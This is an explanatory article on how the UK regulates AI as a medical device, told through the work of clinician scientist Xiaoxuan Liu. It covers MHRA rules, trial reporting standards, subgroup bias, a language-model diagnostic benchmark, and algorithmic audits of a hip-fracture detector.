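# Xiaoxuan Liu on regulating AI as a medical device

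## Liu's roles and how the UK regulates medical AI

Xiaoxuan Liu, who goes by Xiao, is a clinician scientist, a doctor who also does research. She worked as an eye doctor in the NHS, helped write the reporting standards for clinical trials of artificial intelligence, and has advised the UK regulator of medicines and devices. She is now Health Research Lead at Microsoft AI. Her field is AI as a medical device (AIaMD), the regulators' term for software that uses AI for a medical purpose and therefore falls under medical device law. One such product looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and another calculates insulin doses from continuous blood glucose readings.

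Treating software as a device raises four practical questions: what evidence it needs before it goes on sale, how to detect its errors once hospitals use it, how to control updates, and how far regulators in different countries should agree. Liu has worked on these questions as an author, an adviser, and a reviewer of other people's drafts, so not every document with her name in it states her view.

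### From developer to patient

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK, and in Great Britain it does so under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024) describes a device as an instrument, apparatus, appliance, material or other article intended for use on human beings for a medical purpose. Medical purposes include diagnosing, preventing or treating disease, treating an injury, replacing or modifying a part or process of the body, and contraception. The same test applies to software, whether it runs alone or with other equipment. The government also plans to add a definition of software to the regulations, which the MHRA's *Chapter 10 software as a medical device* words as "A set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data". Almost any program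 fits that definition, but a program such as a step counter is not a medical device unless it is intended for a medical purpose.

The manufacturer states that purpose. The statement, called the intended purpose, covers what the device is for, which patients it is for, and who will use it, and it determines what the manufacturer must later prove. For example, if a program that reads chest X-rays is intended to mark suspicious areas for a radiologist, the manufacturer has to show that radiologists read well with the marks in front of them. If the program is intended to clear normal films with no radiologist looking, the manufacturer has to show that it very rarely misses disease on its own. The MHRA warns in its *Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme roadmap* of "hydra devices", products with many specific purposes and no overarching one. A vague intended purpose makes it hard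 to say later what clinical evidence would be enough.

The device's risk class, from Class I (lowest) to Class III (highest), then determines who checks it. The Regulatory Horizons Council, an independent committee that advises the government on rules for new technology, describes the process in *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence as a Medical Device* (2022). Manufacturers certify Class I devices themselves. For the higher classes, an Approved Body, an organisation that the MHRA designates for the task, must check that the device meets the legal requirements. The MHRA does not assess the device itself, but the manufacturer must register it with the MHRA before putting it on the market. For a transitional period, devices that meet the corresponding EU law may also be sold in Great Britain.

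The bottom class is the weak point. The MHRA acknowledged in 2024 that many AI products sit there, and these reach the market with no independent check. In its roadmap, the agency says the 2002 regulations do not classify software in proportion to its risk. It plans to move many of these products up a class, which would require an Approved Body to review them. This would add to the Approved Bodies' workload, and in 2022 the Regulatory Horizons Council had already found a significant gap between the demand for reviews of AI devices and the bodies' capacity, which was causing delays. The MHRA was also short of staff. In April 2024 it had about three full-time staff working on AI devices, and it expected to have seven or eight within the year.

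At this point, the manufacturer may sell the device. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) helps decide whether the NHS should use it, and publishes a framework of the evidence it expects for digital health products. Each hospital also decides for itself whether to install the device. The Regulatory Horizons Council recommended that the manufacturer and hospital first gather evidence that the device will perform safely at that site. They could test it on the hospital's past records or run a silent trial, in which the device works on live patient data but its output does not affect care. The Council also wanted their contract to specify how they would monitor the device and to include a "Plan B" in case they had to withdraw it.

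Manufacturers still have duties after the sale. They must collect and review data on the device's safety and performance in use, which is called post-market surveillance, and report safety incidents to the MHRA. Patients and staff can also report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

### Why AI fits these rules badly

Device law developed around physical products. Syringe pumps from the same factory are much alike, so an assessor who has examined the design and the production line knows a good deal about all of them. In 2026, an official review of the rules, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, observed that current approaches were largely meant for products that are "easier to reliably assess at a single point in time", as quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

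An AI device is harder to assess in that way because its performance comes from data. A model learns from examples and tends to do worse on types of patients who are rare in those examples. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, cite an algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury that performed worse for women because its training data included too few of them. The Regulatory Horizons Council distinguishes two ways a lack of data can harm a group. The device is likely to be less accurate for a group that is scarce in the training data. If a group is scarce in the test data, nobody knows how accurate the device is for them, and the Council counts that uncertainty as a possible harm in itself. An overall accuracy figure can hide both problems, so regulators now ask for subgroup performance, which is accuracy measured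 separately for different groups of patients.

Performance also varies by site. The same software may give worse results at a hospital with different scanners or a different mix of patients. How well a device performs in new settings is called its generalisability. No single assessment before sale can cover every hospital that will later buy the product. Wider use also increases the potential harm, and the Council pointed out that an undetected fault in a national screening programme could harm people across the population for months or years before anyone noticed, if anyone ever did.

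An AI device or its accuracy can also change after approval. An adaptive algorithm changes as it receives new data, so the device can drift from the version that the Approved Body examined. A locked algorithm stays the same until someone releases a new version, but the MHRA notes in its roadmap that a static model can lose accuracy simply because patients and clinical practice change. If the manufacturer updates the device, it is no longer the version that was approved.

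Clinicians may misread an AI's output or be unable to tell how the algorithm reached it. The MHRA therefore holds that tests should measure how the human and the AI perform together, and that a good score for the model alone is not enough.

Even so, the Regulatory Horizons Council was not persuaded that AI needs its own law. The people it interviewed thought existing legislation was largely fit for purpose and warned against "AI exceptionalism", but they wanted standards and guidance on how to apply the law to AI. The Council therefore asked for a "legislatively light" system, because guidance is quicker to revise than statute and the field moves fast. This argument is good for technical details such as test methods, but weaker for the Class I problem, because the law itself lets manufacturers skip the independent check and guidance cannot require one.

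### The MHRA's change programme

The MHRA had set out to deal with these problems a year before the Council reported. It announced its *Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme* (2021) on 16 September 2021 and published the roadmap on 17 October 2022. The programme aims to assure patients that the devices are acceptably safe and work as intended, make the requirements clear to manufacturers, and remove duplication by aligning the MHRA's requirements with those of NICE, NHS England and regulators abroad. Eight of its eleven work packages concern medical software in general, and the other three concern AI. One of these deals with evidence and bias, and another with how far people can understand a model's output. The third deals with algorithms that change, and is called Project Ship of Theseus after the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship once every plank has been replaced.

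The MHRA always meant to deliver most of this as guidance, and most of what exists is guidance. A heading in the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI* sums up the position in 2025 as "Principles, not laws (for now)". By February 2025, according to the MHRA's *Software and artificial intelligence (AI) as a medical device*, the agency had issued guidance on writing an intended purpose and on reporting incidents that involve software. It had also agreed three sets of principles with the US Food and Drug Administration and Health Canada, on good machine learning practice, transparency, and predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). A PCCP is agreed in advance and sets out which updates a manufacturer may make without a new approval and how it will test each one.

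The roadmap did call for legislation on a few items, including the new risk classes, cybersecurity requirements and PCCPs. Progress on these has been slow. In April 2024 the MHRA still described the reclassification as a future change. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*, online by June 2026, describes PCCPs as "not yet formalised" in the 2002 regulations, although the agency supports their use. Since June 2025, however, new regulations in Great Britain have imposed stricter post-market surveillance duties on the makers of all medical devices, including AI. Some of the guidance is also late. The roadmap promised a first draft linking good machine learning practice to the legal requirements before the end of 2022, but in April 2024 the MHRA still listed guidance on good machine learning practice as planned.

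The next stage will follow the National Commission, which the MHRA set up in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. On 6 October 2026, the government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations and set out first steps for each (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

### Liu's posts and interests

Liu qualified in medicine at the University of Birmingham in 2015 and took a PhD there between 2017 and 2021. Her thesis was about measuring inflammation inside the eye with optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the eye's tissues in cross-section. Before working on device regulation, she also led the clinical validation of an automated method for this measurement.

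As of March 2026, the University of Birmingham's *Dr Xiaoxuan Liu MBChB, PhD* listed her as an honorary associate professor at the university, Principal Scientist and Health Research Lead at Microsoft AI, deputy editor of the journal *NEJM AI*, and a board member of the MHRA's AI Airlock, a scheme for trying out regulatory approaches on real AI devices. She previously worked as an NHS ophthalmology doctor and as a health scientist at Apple. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that applications for the Airlock's third phase opened in October 2026.

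Her role as adviser to the MHRA is harder to date. PMAC's *Xiaoxuan Liu*, a 2025 conference biography, and BMJ Future Health's *Xiao Liu* both describe her as an adviser to the agency on AI as a medical device. The second also mentions her Microsoft post. But the university lists her direct work with the MHRA among projects she "previously led", and gives her seat on the Airlock board as her current tie to the regulator.

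These positions give Liu interests in both regulating health AI and building it. She has worked for the MHRA, which applies the device rules, and for NICE, whose evidence standards she helped to write. Her biographies do not include how much of that work either body funded. She now works for Microsoft, which builds health AI. Shroff (2025), in *Microsoft’s MAI‑DxO outperforms doctors on complex case sets*, reported that a Microsoft diagnostic system solved 85.5 percent of 304 published clinical cases. There is no mention of that system in Liu's biographies. But if Microsoft sold such a product in Great Britain for diagnosing patients, it would have to go through the route described above, which is overseen by the MHRA, and Liu sits on the MHRA's sandbox board.

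The university discloses the Microsoft post and the Airlock seat on the same page. Liu has made no known public comment on how the two roles fit together or how the board handles members' outside interests.

### Who wrote what

Alastair Denniston, an NHS eye doctor and professor of regulatory science at Birmingham, has published with Liu since at least 2016, and readers can easily credit one with the other's work. Denniston led the Regulatory Horizons Council's 2022 report, with support from Parag Vyas and a team of civil servants. The acknowledgements list Liu among those who reviewed a draft, but do not mark her as an interviewee. The recommendations are therefore the Council's, and her review of a draft is not evidence that she agreed with any particular one.

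The report did cite her published research. The Council took its definition of AI from the paper on CONSORT-AI, the reporting standard for AI trials of which Liu was first author. It also named the medical algorithmic audit, a procedure for finding a device's errors that she developed with five co-authors, as one way to monitor safety. In its roadmap, the MHRA said it expected to draw on such audits and committed to working with STANDING Together, the project on bias in health data that Liu helped to lead. These cases are better evidence of her influence than the draft review, because in each one an official body chose to use ideas she had argued for in print.

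Liu's role in other official documents varies. Birmingham Health Partners' *BHP Centre for Regulatory Science and Innovation*, from the research centre where she has led the work on AI, credits her and Denniston with "academic leadership" of NICE's 2022 evidence standards. It says only that she "supported" three later publications: the World Health Organization's 2023 report on regulating AI in health, a 2023 Ada Lovelace Institute study, and the UK's 2024 review of equity in medical devices.

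Denniston also chairs the National Commission. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* lists twelve members, not including Liu. Specialist working groups assisted the commission, but as of April 2026 the MHRA had not yet published their members' names.

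## What evidence a device should have before it is sold

A manufacturer that wants to sell a medical AI device usually has an accuracy figure from its own test data, but Liu's papers give several reasons why that figure is not enough. The device may be less accurate on other hospitals' patients, and even an accurate device may not make anyone healthier. A good average can hide poor results for one group of patients. And a regulator can judge only what the manufacturer and researchers report. Liu and co-authors made these points in separate papers between 2019 and 2024. Most of the papers focus more on how researchers should test and report AI than on what the law should require.

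### Accuracy on other patients

In 2019, few researchers had checked whether medical AI worked on patients from outside the original dataset. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019) reviewed studies that compared deep learning, the technique behind most modern image recognition, with clinicians reading the same kinds of medical image. It included 82 studies from 31,587 records published between January 2012 and June 2019. Only 25 studies tested the model on outside data, and only 14 of those tested clinicians on the same cases.

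In the review's pooled results from these 14 studies, deep learning correctly identified 87.0% of people with the disease (sensitivity), and clinicians identified 86.4%. Deep learning correctly cleared 92.5% of people without the disease (specificity), and clinicians cleared 90.5%. The margins of error overlapped widely. Liu and colleagues concluded that the two performed equally well, but they stressed that few studies allowed a fair comparison and that poor reporting made the accuracy figures hard to trust. The pooled figures also used the most accurate result from each study. Across the 69 studies with enough data to calculate it, sensitivity ranged from 9.7% to 100%.

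These numbers describe image classifiers from before mid-2019 and are no guide to the accuracy of a current device. The point about method still applies, because a model can reach the right answer for a reason that holds in only one place. The Regulatory Horizons Council gives the example of a model that learns to link pneumonia with the type of X-ray machine common in intensive care. It may then miss pneumonia in an outpatient whose X-ray comes from a different machine. Other models have linked skin cancer with the rulers and pen marks that appear in doctors' photographs of suspicious moles. More test images from the same hospital would not expose this kind of fault, since they would contain the same clue.

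The Council's fourth recommendation would require manufacturers to show that they have looked for poor generalisability and bias and reduced the risks. Ideally they would test the device on different populations, on different scanners and over a long period. The Council wants this evidence in the technical file that manufacturers give to the Approved Body.

### From accuracy to benefit

A correct output helps a patient only if someone acts on it well. In the paper that introduced CONSORT-AI, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) give the example of a program that estimates the probability that a mole is cancerous. Doctors still need a rule for using the estimate, such as removing the mole when the probability is above 80%. A lower threshold would mean more operations and fewer missed cancers,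 even with the same model.

A randomised controlled trial can test the model and the rule together. Researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the device and compare the results. Such trials of AI used to be very scarce. When the CONSORT-AI team searched the main US trial registry in May 2019, they found 316 registered trials of AI, of which 62 were complete and seven had published results. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024), a review with Liu as last author, found 65 randomised trials from roughly the two years after September 2020. For generative AI alone, *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found 73 trials published between 2022 and April 2026, with 24,150 participants.

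Researchers now run trials of medical AI, but many of the trials are small. The median number of participants was 186 in the 2024 review and 100 in the 2026 one. Of the 65 earlier trials, 39 took place at a single centre, so they don't show whether the results would hold elsewhere. Some trials also don't measure patients' health. Trials of AI that helps doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy usually count how many adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, the doctor finds. That count is much closer to a measure of benefit than accuracy on stored images is, but it doesn't show how many cancers were prevented.

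CONSORT-AI calls randomised trials the gold standard. It does not say which devices need one before sale.

### Averages and the groups inside them

A program's overall sensitivity can hide poor performance in a small group. Suppose a program screens 1,000 people who all have a disease. It finds 828 of the 900 people in one group, a sensitivity of 92%, and 70 of the 100 in the other, a sensitivity of 70%. Its overall sensitivity is 89.8%, even though it misses 30% of cases in the smaller group and 8% in the larger one. If its sensitivity in the smaller group fell to 50%, the overall figure would still be 87.8%.

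Separate figures for each group would reveal the gap, although figures for small groups are rough. If the test data contained only ten cases from the smaller group and the program found seven, its true sensitivity there could be from about 35% to 93%. The Regulatory Horizons Council wants manufacturers to report results by age, sex and ethnicity even when a study is too small for a formal comparison. This is sensible because even a very uncertain figure at least shows the assessor that the device's performance in that group is unknown.

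STANDING Together, the project on bias in health data, deals with the data behind such figures. Alderman and colleagues, with Liu as last author, set out 29 recommendations in two parts, one for people who compile health datasets and one for people who use them. They ask compilers to document who is in the data and what its limitations are. They ask users to look for bias, record their choices and test how the model performs in different groups, especially those with worse health. An assessor could use this documentation to check whether the patients in the data resemble the patients in the device's intended purpose. Missing documentation would count as a limitation of the dataset. But the recommendations are meant to prompt inquiry and are explicitly not a checklist, so an Approved Body could not use them as a pass mark without further work.

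Figures for each group can also mislead if what the model predicts is biased. Alderman and colleagues cite a program for allocating healthcare that used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Health services had spent too little on Black patients for how ill they were, so the program underestimated their illness. Checking how well it predicted costs in each group would not have exposed this, because the costs were the faulty measure.

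STANDING Together aims to make devices safe for everyone and not only "safe on average", a contrast the Council had drawn two years earlier. The Council would approve a device that performs unequally across groups if it is safe in each one, but would require the manufacturer to keep working on the weaker results. It argued that some way of dividing patients will always show a difference, and that many differences are trivial. Requiring exactly equal performance might keep every device off the market.

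The example above is still hard to judge. A program that finds 70% of cases in the smaller group could help those patients if clinicians working alone would find 60%, but relying on it would harm them if clinicians would find 85%. The Council names no threshold, and an assessor cannot set one without knowing how well patients do at present.

### What trial reports should contain

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* describes the risk that regulators and buyers may approve or purchase a device on incomplete information. Two reporting guidelines, CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, are meant to reduce that risk. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general checklist for reports of randomised trials. SPIRIT-AI adds 15 to the checklist for protocols, the plans that researchers write before a trial starts (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Guidelines for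 clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). An international group chose the items through two rounds of surveys and a two-day meeting of 31 people, where each item needed 80% of the votes.

Several CONSORT-AI items are relevant to approval. Researchers should state which version of the algorithm they tested and whether it changed during the trial. They should say which input data they accepted and how they handled poor-quality data. If they excluded blurred scans, for instance, the trial doesn't show how the device performs on the blurred scans a busy clinic will also produce. They should also explain how the device's output influenced decisions about care, and report any analysis of its errors or justify not having done one.

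SPIRIT-AI asks researchers to set out their plan for that error analysis in advance. It also asks them to describe the existing evidence for the device and consider whether it comes from a similar use, setting and population.

Neither list of additional items includes subgroup performance. The CONSORT-AI paper says only that investigators should be encouraged to explore how error rates differ between groups. A trial report could therefore satisfy all 14 CONSORT-AI items while giving only average performance.

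Martindale and colleagues checked how well the 65 trials followed CONSORT-AI. The median trial met 90% of all the items and 86% of the items specific to AI. Only ten trials reported using CONSORT-AI. Those ten met a median of 96% of the items, compared with 84% for trials that mentioned no guideline, though this may be because careful researchers are more likely to cite one. Of the 52 journals involved, two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it.

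The high median hides some serious gaps. The table compares this review with the 2026 one on generative AI.

| What the report should state | Martindale and colleagues: 65 trials of AI | Ko and colleagues: 74 reports on generative AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version of the algorithm | 20% | 23% |
| Which input data qualified | 74% | 4% |
| Handling of poor-quality input | 63% | 0% |
| Analysis of performance errors | 77% | 36% |
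| Access to the AI or its code | 42% | 42% |

The two columns use different scoring. Ko and colleagues counted an item only if the report answered every question they had drawn from it, and they left out inapplicable items. Martindale and colleagues counted inapplicable items as met. Liu was one of the two people who scored the AI items for that study. Because the methods differ, the fall from 74% to 4% does not prove that reporting has collapsed. The version figure is low under both methods, and this may be the worst gap for a regulator, because without a version number nobody can tell whether the trial tested the product now for sale.

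CONSORT-AI sets rules for how trials are reported. A journal can reject a paper that ignores them, but CONSORT-AI does not oblige a manufacturer to run a trial. According to Martindale and colleagues, the MHRA, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the World Health Organization have all referred to it. Those references do not make it law; the legal requirements are in the device regulations.

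NICE's Evidence Standards Framework, which Liu helped to write, informs which products the NHS chooses, not which ones can be sold. A manufacturer can therefore legally sell a device without the evidence NICE expects. The Regulatory Horizons Council wanted NICE and hospitals to ask for the same evidence on generalisability and bias as the Approved Body does, so that a weakness missed at one stage might be found at the next.

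That would be easier if the evidence were public. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, examined 20 regulators' databases as they stood in May 2025. Liu is not an author of this paper, but Denniston is. Very few regulators, including those of the US and Japan, published information on the clinical studies behind an approval. The UK database omitted this information and even the names of devices. Manufacturers have no duty to publish the evidence they give to regulators, and some say it is commercially sensitive. A device's name may also change between the study and the sale, which makes the study hard to find.

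Ong and colleagues would ideally make publication compulsory. This requirement would go further than CONSORT-AI, which can improve only the trials that researchers choose to write up.

### Language models with many uses

These standards depend on knowing what a device is for. A program that reads chest X-rays has one task, but people can ask a general-purpose language model almost anything. The Regulatory Horizons Council says that when nobody can see how a device reaches its output, the assessor needs good clinical evidence for every situation covered by its intended purpose, or a reliable way of catching failures once the device is in use. No manufacturer could list every situation for a general-purpose model. If the model's developer claims no medical purpose, it may not count as a medical device, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

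Researchers can still test one use at a time, as the 73 trials of generative AI show. But a version number identifies a language model less fully than it identifies an X-ray program. Two products built on the same model can behave differently if they have different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) or different settings for generating text. Ko and colleagues point out that CONSORT-AI does not cover either. Errors are also harder to define. Liu and her co-authors on the 2024 review had trouble deciding what would count as an error by a therapy chatbot, beyond obvious nonsense, and suggested that future versions of CONSORT-AI address language models.

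Another approach is to examine the underlying model before anyone builds a medical product on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) considers what regulators of such models could learn from the FDA, which requires drug and device makers to provide evidence before they sell their products. Liu supported this study but did not write it.

Liu has since co-written, with 14 others, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which describes Microsoft's language-model system for diagnosis, mentioned earlier. The team turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The system, or a doctor, started with a short summary of the patient and had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. A second language model with access to the case file supplied the answers, and a third judged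 the diagnosis.

Using OpenAI's o3 model, the system was right in 80% of cases, while generalist doctors from the US and UK averaged 20%. Its tests and visits also cost less, at an estimated $2,397 per case compared with $2,963 for the doctors. The 85.5% given earlier came from a version set up for maximum accuracy.

The study meets some of the standards above. The team held back the 56 most recent cases until development was over, and many of these cases were too new to have been in the models' training data. Doctors reviewed 508 of the second model's answers and found that none gave away the diagnosis.

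But the held-back cases came from the same journal as the rest, and no real patient took part. When a doctor or the system ordered a test that was not in the published case, the second model made up a plausible result. Difficult published cases also cannot show how often the system would wrongly diagnose an ordinary patient with a rare disease. A benchmark study does not have to answer these questions, but by the standards Liu helped write, it is a good reason to run a trial and not enough evidence to sell the system. Liu has made no known statement about what evidence this system would need.

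The University of Birmingham says that Liu has also led real-world trials of language models for community health workers in places with few resources, in collaboration with the global health organisation PATH. The university does not give the results.

Published work on the same question, which may or may not belong to that project, is promising but incomplete. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, evaluators gave answers to health workers' questions a score out of five. Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.56, which was 0.83 points above local general practitioners. The evaluators seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers to the clinicians' short ones, so style may explain part of the gap. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* is a plan for an observational study with community health workers in Rwanda. The study would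 test the models in real healthcare, but without random assignment it will be hard to show that they make patients healthier.

### Slow trials and new versions

Manufacturers can reasonably object that a trial takes years and that the product will have changed by the end. Martindale and colleagues note that AI devices are reaching the market with supporting evidence published years earlier. The o3 model in the Microsoft study is from 2025, and newer models have already surpassed it. Requiring a new trial of every version could keep better software from patients.

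Old evidence can still be useful after a device is updated, but the new version may need more. The missing version numbers also matter here, because if researchers record the version they tested, an assessor can check what has changed since and whether the change matters. A new layout for the results screen might require a short test with clinicians, while a retrained model might require new accuracy tests on outside data.

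The Regulatory Horizons Council's sixth recommendation is more general: it would let manufacturers release a device early, where that is safe, and collect more of the evidence afterwards. The Council proposed provisional registration with the MHRA and a faster route for products that the NHS urgently needs and that already have enough safety data. It also backed an "early deployment" option in NICE's framework for products whose makers are still gathering evidence.

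This fits awkwardly with the Council's fourth recommendation, that manufacturers should provide evidence on bias before sale. The Council accepts that some manufacturers cannot get diverse data in advance, and says that the regulator could then require them to collect it after release, but it sets no deadline. Patients missing from the early data would be using a device that nobody had properly tested on people like them. For these patients, early release is defensible only if the hospital watches their results closely and the regulator can withdraw the device.

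## Finding errors and monitoring performance in use

A hospital that buys a medical AI device can look for errors by testing it on the hospital's past records (local validation), running a silent trial, tracking performance in routine use, or reporting incidents in which the device harmed or could have harmed a patient. Each method finds errors that the others miss. Liu and her co-authors proposed the medical algorithmic audit as a way to investigate errors found by any of these methods and decide what to do about them.

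### Four ways to look for errors

In local validation, a hospital with a program that looks for hip fractures in X-rays might run it on last year's X-rays, for which doctors already know the diagnosis. This is quick, and it can reveal that the program misses more fractures at that hospital than it did in the manufacturer's tests. But old X-rays may differ from the ones arriving now, and the test doesn't show what doctors will do with the program's answers.

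In a silent trial, the program analyses X-rays as they arrive, but doctors don't see its output. The trial can expose practical faults, such as images that reach the program in the wrong format or too late to be useful. CANAIRI, an international collaboration on trials of healthcare AI, promotes silent trials as a step between testing on stored data and use in care. Because doctors don't see the output, these trials can't show whether they would believe a wrong answer or ignore a right one. A trial of a few weeks may also include no examples of a rare fracture.

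Routine monitoring starts once doctors use the program's output. The hospital or the manufacturer compares the program's answers with later diagnoses and looks for changes over time. This can reveal a drop in performance after a new scanner is installed, or a problem in how staff use the program, but only if someone eventually establishes the correct diagnosis.

Incident reporting depends on a person noticing harm and suspecting the device. It can reveal a single serious failure that would barely change an average, but it can't measure how often the device fails, because it leaves out errors nobody noticed. If the device marks an X-ray as normal and the patient comes back a week later with an obvious fracture, staff may record a missed fracture without mentioning the device.

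Testing before use cannot replace the last two methods. The MHRA concludes in its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* that controlled tests alone do not reproduce real-world performance well enough, and that manufacturers should plan their monitoring from the start.

### How the audit works

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, wanted evaluators to focus less on an AI system's best performance and more on "the worst mistake it could make". They adapted a procedure that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues had designed for organisations to check their own AI. They count any inaccurate output as an error. They also count a correct output that the system reached for a bad reason, such as the pen marks in the skin cancer example, because it signals a high risk of later mistakes. They call errors that recur under particular conditions a failure mode.

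The audit paper's worked example is a hip-fracture program developed in Adelaide, Australia. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) published the full results in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a joint senior author of the audit paper, helped develop the program and also audited it. The example therefore shows what a developer with full access can find, which may be more than an ordinary hospital could.

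In the first stage, scoping, the auditors write down the device's intended purpose and its intended impact, meaning what should improve if it works. The manufacturer defines the purpose. The hospital checks that its plans fit that purpose and decides what impact it wants. The Adelaide program was meant to find fractures at the top of the thigh bone in emergency patients, and its intended impact included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. The auditors also name any outcomes so serious that they should never happen.

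In the next stage, mapping, the auditors trace the patient's path before and after the program gives its answer and list what could go wrong at each step. This is a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering. The manufacturer describes the program's known weaknesses, and the hospital describes its patients, staff and existing safety checks.

The auditors then rank the risks by how severe each failure would be, how often it might occur, and how likely staff would be to catch it in time. In the hip-fracture audit, the auditor scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant that the failure could cause injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. The auditor did not score how likely staff were to catch each failure, because most were hard to detect and nearly all would have scored the same. The combined score helps auditors decide which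 risks to examine first, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of safety.

In the third stage, the auditors collect documents and data. As well as the statements and risk analysis from the earlier stages, they need:

- descriptions of the training and test data, including who is in them
- a diagram of how data travels from the scanner to the program, including any images discarded on the way
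- a summary of the model, with its version
- the results of earlier tests and audits
- the model itself, or at least a way to run it on new cases.

Liu and colleagues give low priority to obtaining the complete training data, because a model can make almost no errors on the examples it was trained on and still do badly in a hospital. A description of that data is more practical to share and can suggest which patients it rarely included. Manufacturers also seldom reveal a model's code, but Liu and colleagues argue that a hospital can learn most of what it needs by submitting its own cases and examining the answers, and they want manufacturers to make that possible.

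### Testing the hip-fracture program

In a test before the audit, the program assessed 200 hips with fractures and 200 without. It missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, which gives a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%. None of the doctors tested did better on either measure.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report the AUC, which is the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. A perfect program has an AUC of 1, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The program's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists reading on diagnostic-quality screens. Part of that gap arose because the main comparison counted a radiologist's "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as a negative answer. When the researchers forced the uncertain answers into a yes or no, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

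In the audit's testing stage, a radiologist first reviewed all ten errors and noticed that abnormal bones kept appearing. The team searched the 400 X-rays for similar cases and found six patients with either Paget's disease, which distorts bone, or a severely deformed hip joint. The program got half of these wrong, compared with 2.5% of all cases. With only six patients, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings are not statistically reliable, and say the purpose is to discover where a device might fail. The program also missed a badly displaced fracture, which most doctors would consider easy to spot.

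Auditors also test subgroups they choose in advance. The researchers found nothing alarming in the results by age and sex, and they had no data on ethnicity. They also divided the fractures by type and location. Radiologists did better than the program only on subtle fractures, with an AUC of 0.982 against 0.964. Only nine fractures were subtle, but these are the ones doctors most need help with.

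Choosing subgroups takes medical knowledge, as another example in the paper shows. A program for detecting a collapsed lung had an AUC of 0.94 in patients with a chest drain and 0.77 in those without. Doctors insert the drain to treat the collapsed lung, so the program did best on patients who no longer needed a diagnosis.

Stress tests, which Liu and colleagues call adversarial testing, deliberately change the input to see what makes the system fail. In one study they cite, researchers misled a COVID-19 detector by changing the letters that mark left and right on a chest X-ray. Manufacturers are better placed to run such tests because they control the model, but a hospital can collect real cases that it expects the system to handle badly.

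The most serious problem with the hip-fracture program appeared outside the audit, when the researchers ran it on 81 X-rays from Stanford in California. It missed ten of the 40 fractures, a sensitivity of 75%. The AUC was still 0.980, so the program ranked hips well, but it gave the Stanford fractures lower scores, and many fell below the threshold set in Adelaide. The researchers judged it "clinically unusable" there at that threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to 97.4% but reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. They chose the new threshold after seeing the Stanford results, so it would need a fresh test. Forty fractures is a small sample, but even a generous estimate puts sensitivity at the original threshold at about 86%, far below the Adelaide figure. A hospital could find this fault through local validation before any patient depended on the program.

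### Acting on the results

In the final stage, reflection, the auditors decide whether the risks are acceptable and who should reduce them. The manufacturer can retrain the model, adjust its threshold, or change the instructions or the intended purpose. The hospital cannot change the model, but it can have a clinician check the output, exclude certain patients, or stop using the device. In the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*, Liu said staff could use an audit to "withdraw the AI technology completely if needed", and that the process would work best if clinicians and manufacturers collaborated.

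For the hip-fracture program, Liu and colleagues recommended monitoring patients with deformed thigh bones more closely, and possibly excluding them. This would work only if staff could identify those patients before the program analyzed their X-rays. If the device improves care, exclusion also leaves those patients with the older service.

To avoid arguments during a crisis, the paper also suggests agreeing in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance below which the hospital withdraws the device at once. It says hospitals should report near misses too, because a mistake that one hospital's safety checks catch could injure a patient elsewhere.

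### Why hospitals need to pool results

It is difficult to set a hard stop for rare conditions. Suppose a hospital sees ten cases a year of a rare type of fracture, and the device misses 10% of them on average. By chance, it will miss three or more in about 7% of years. If the true miss rate were 30%, it would still miss two or fewer in about 38% of years. A rule of stopping after three misses in a year would therefore sometimes remove a good device and often leave a bad one in place. A hospital that applied the rule to 20 such fracture types would have at least one false alarm in most years.

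Twenty hospitals could pool 200 cases in a year. They would expect about 60 misses from the worse device and 20 from the better one, and random variation would almost never obscure a difference that large.

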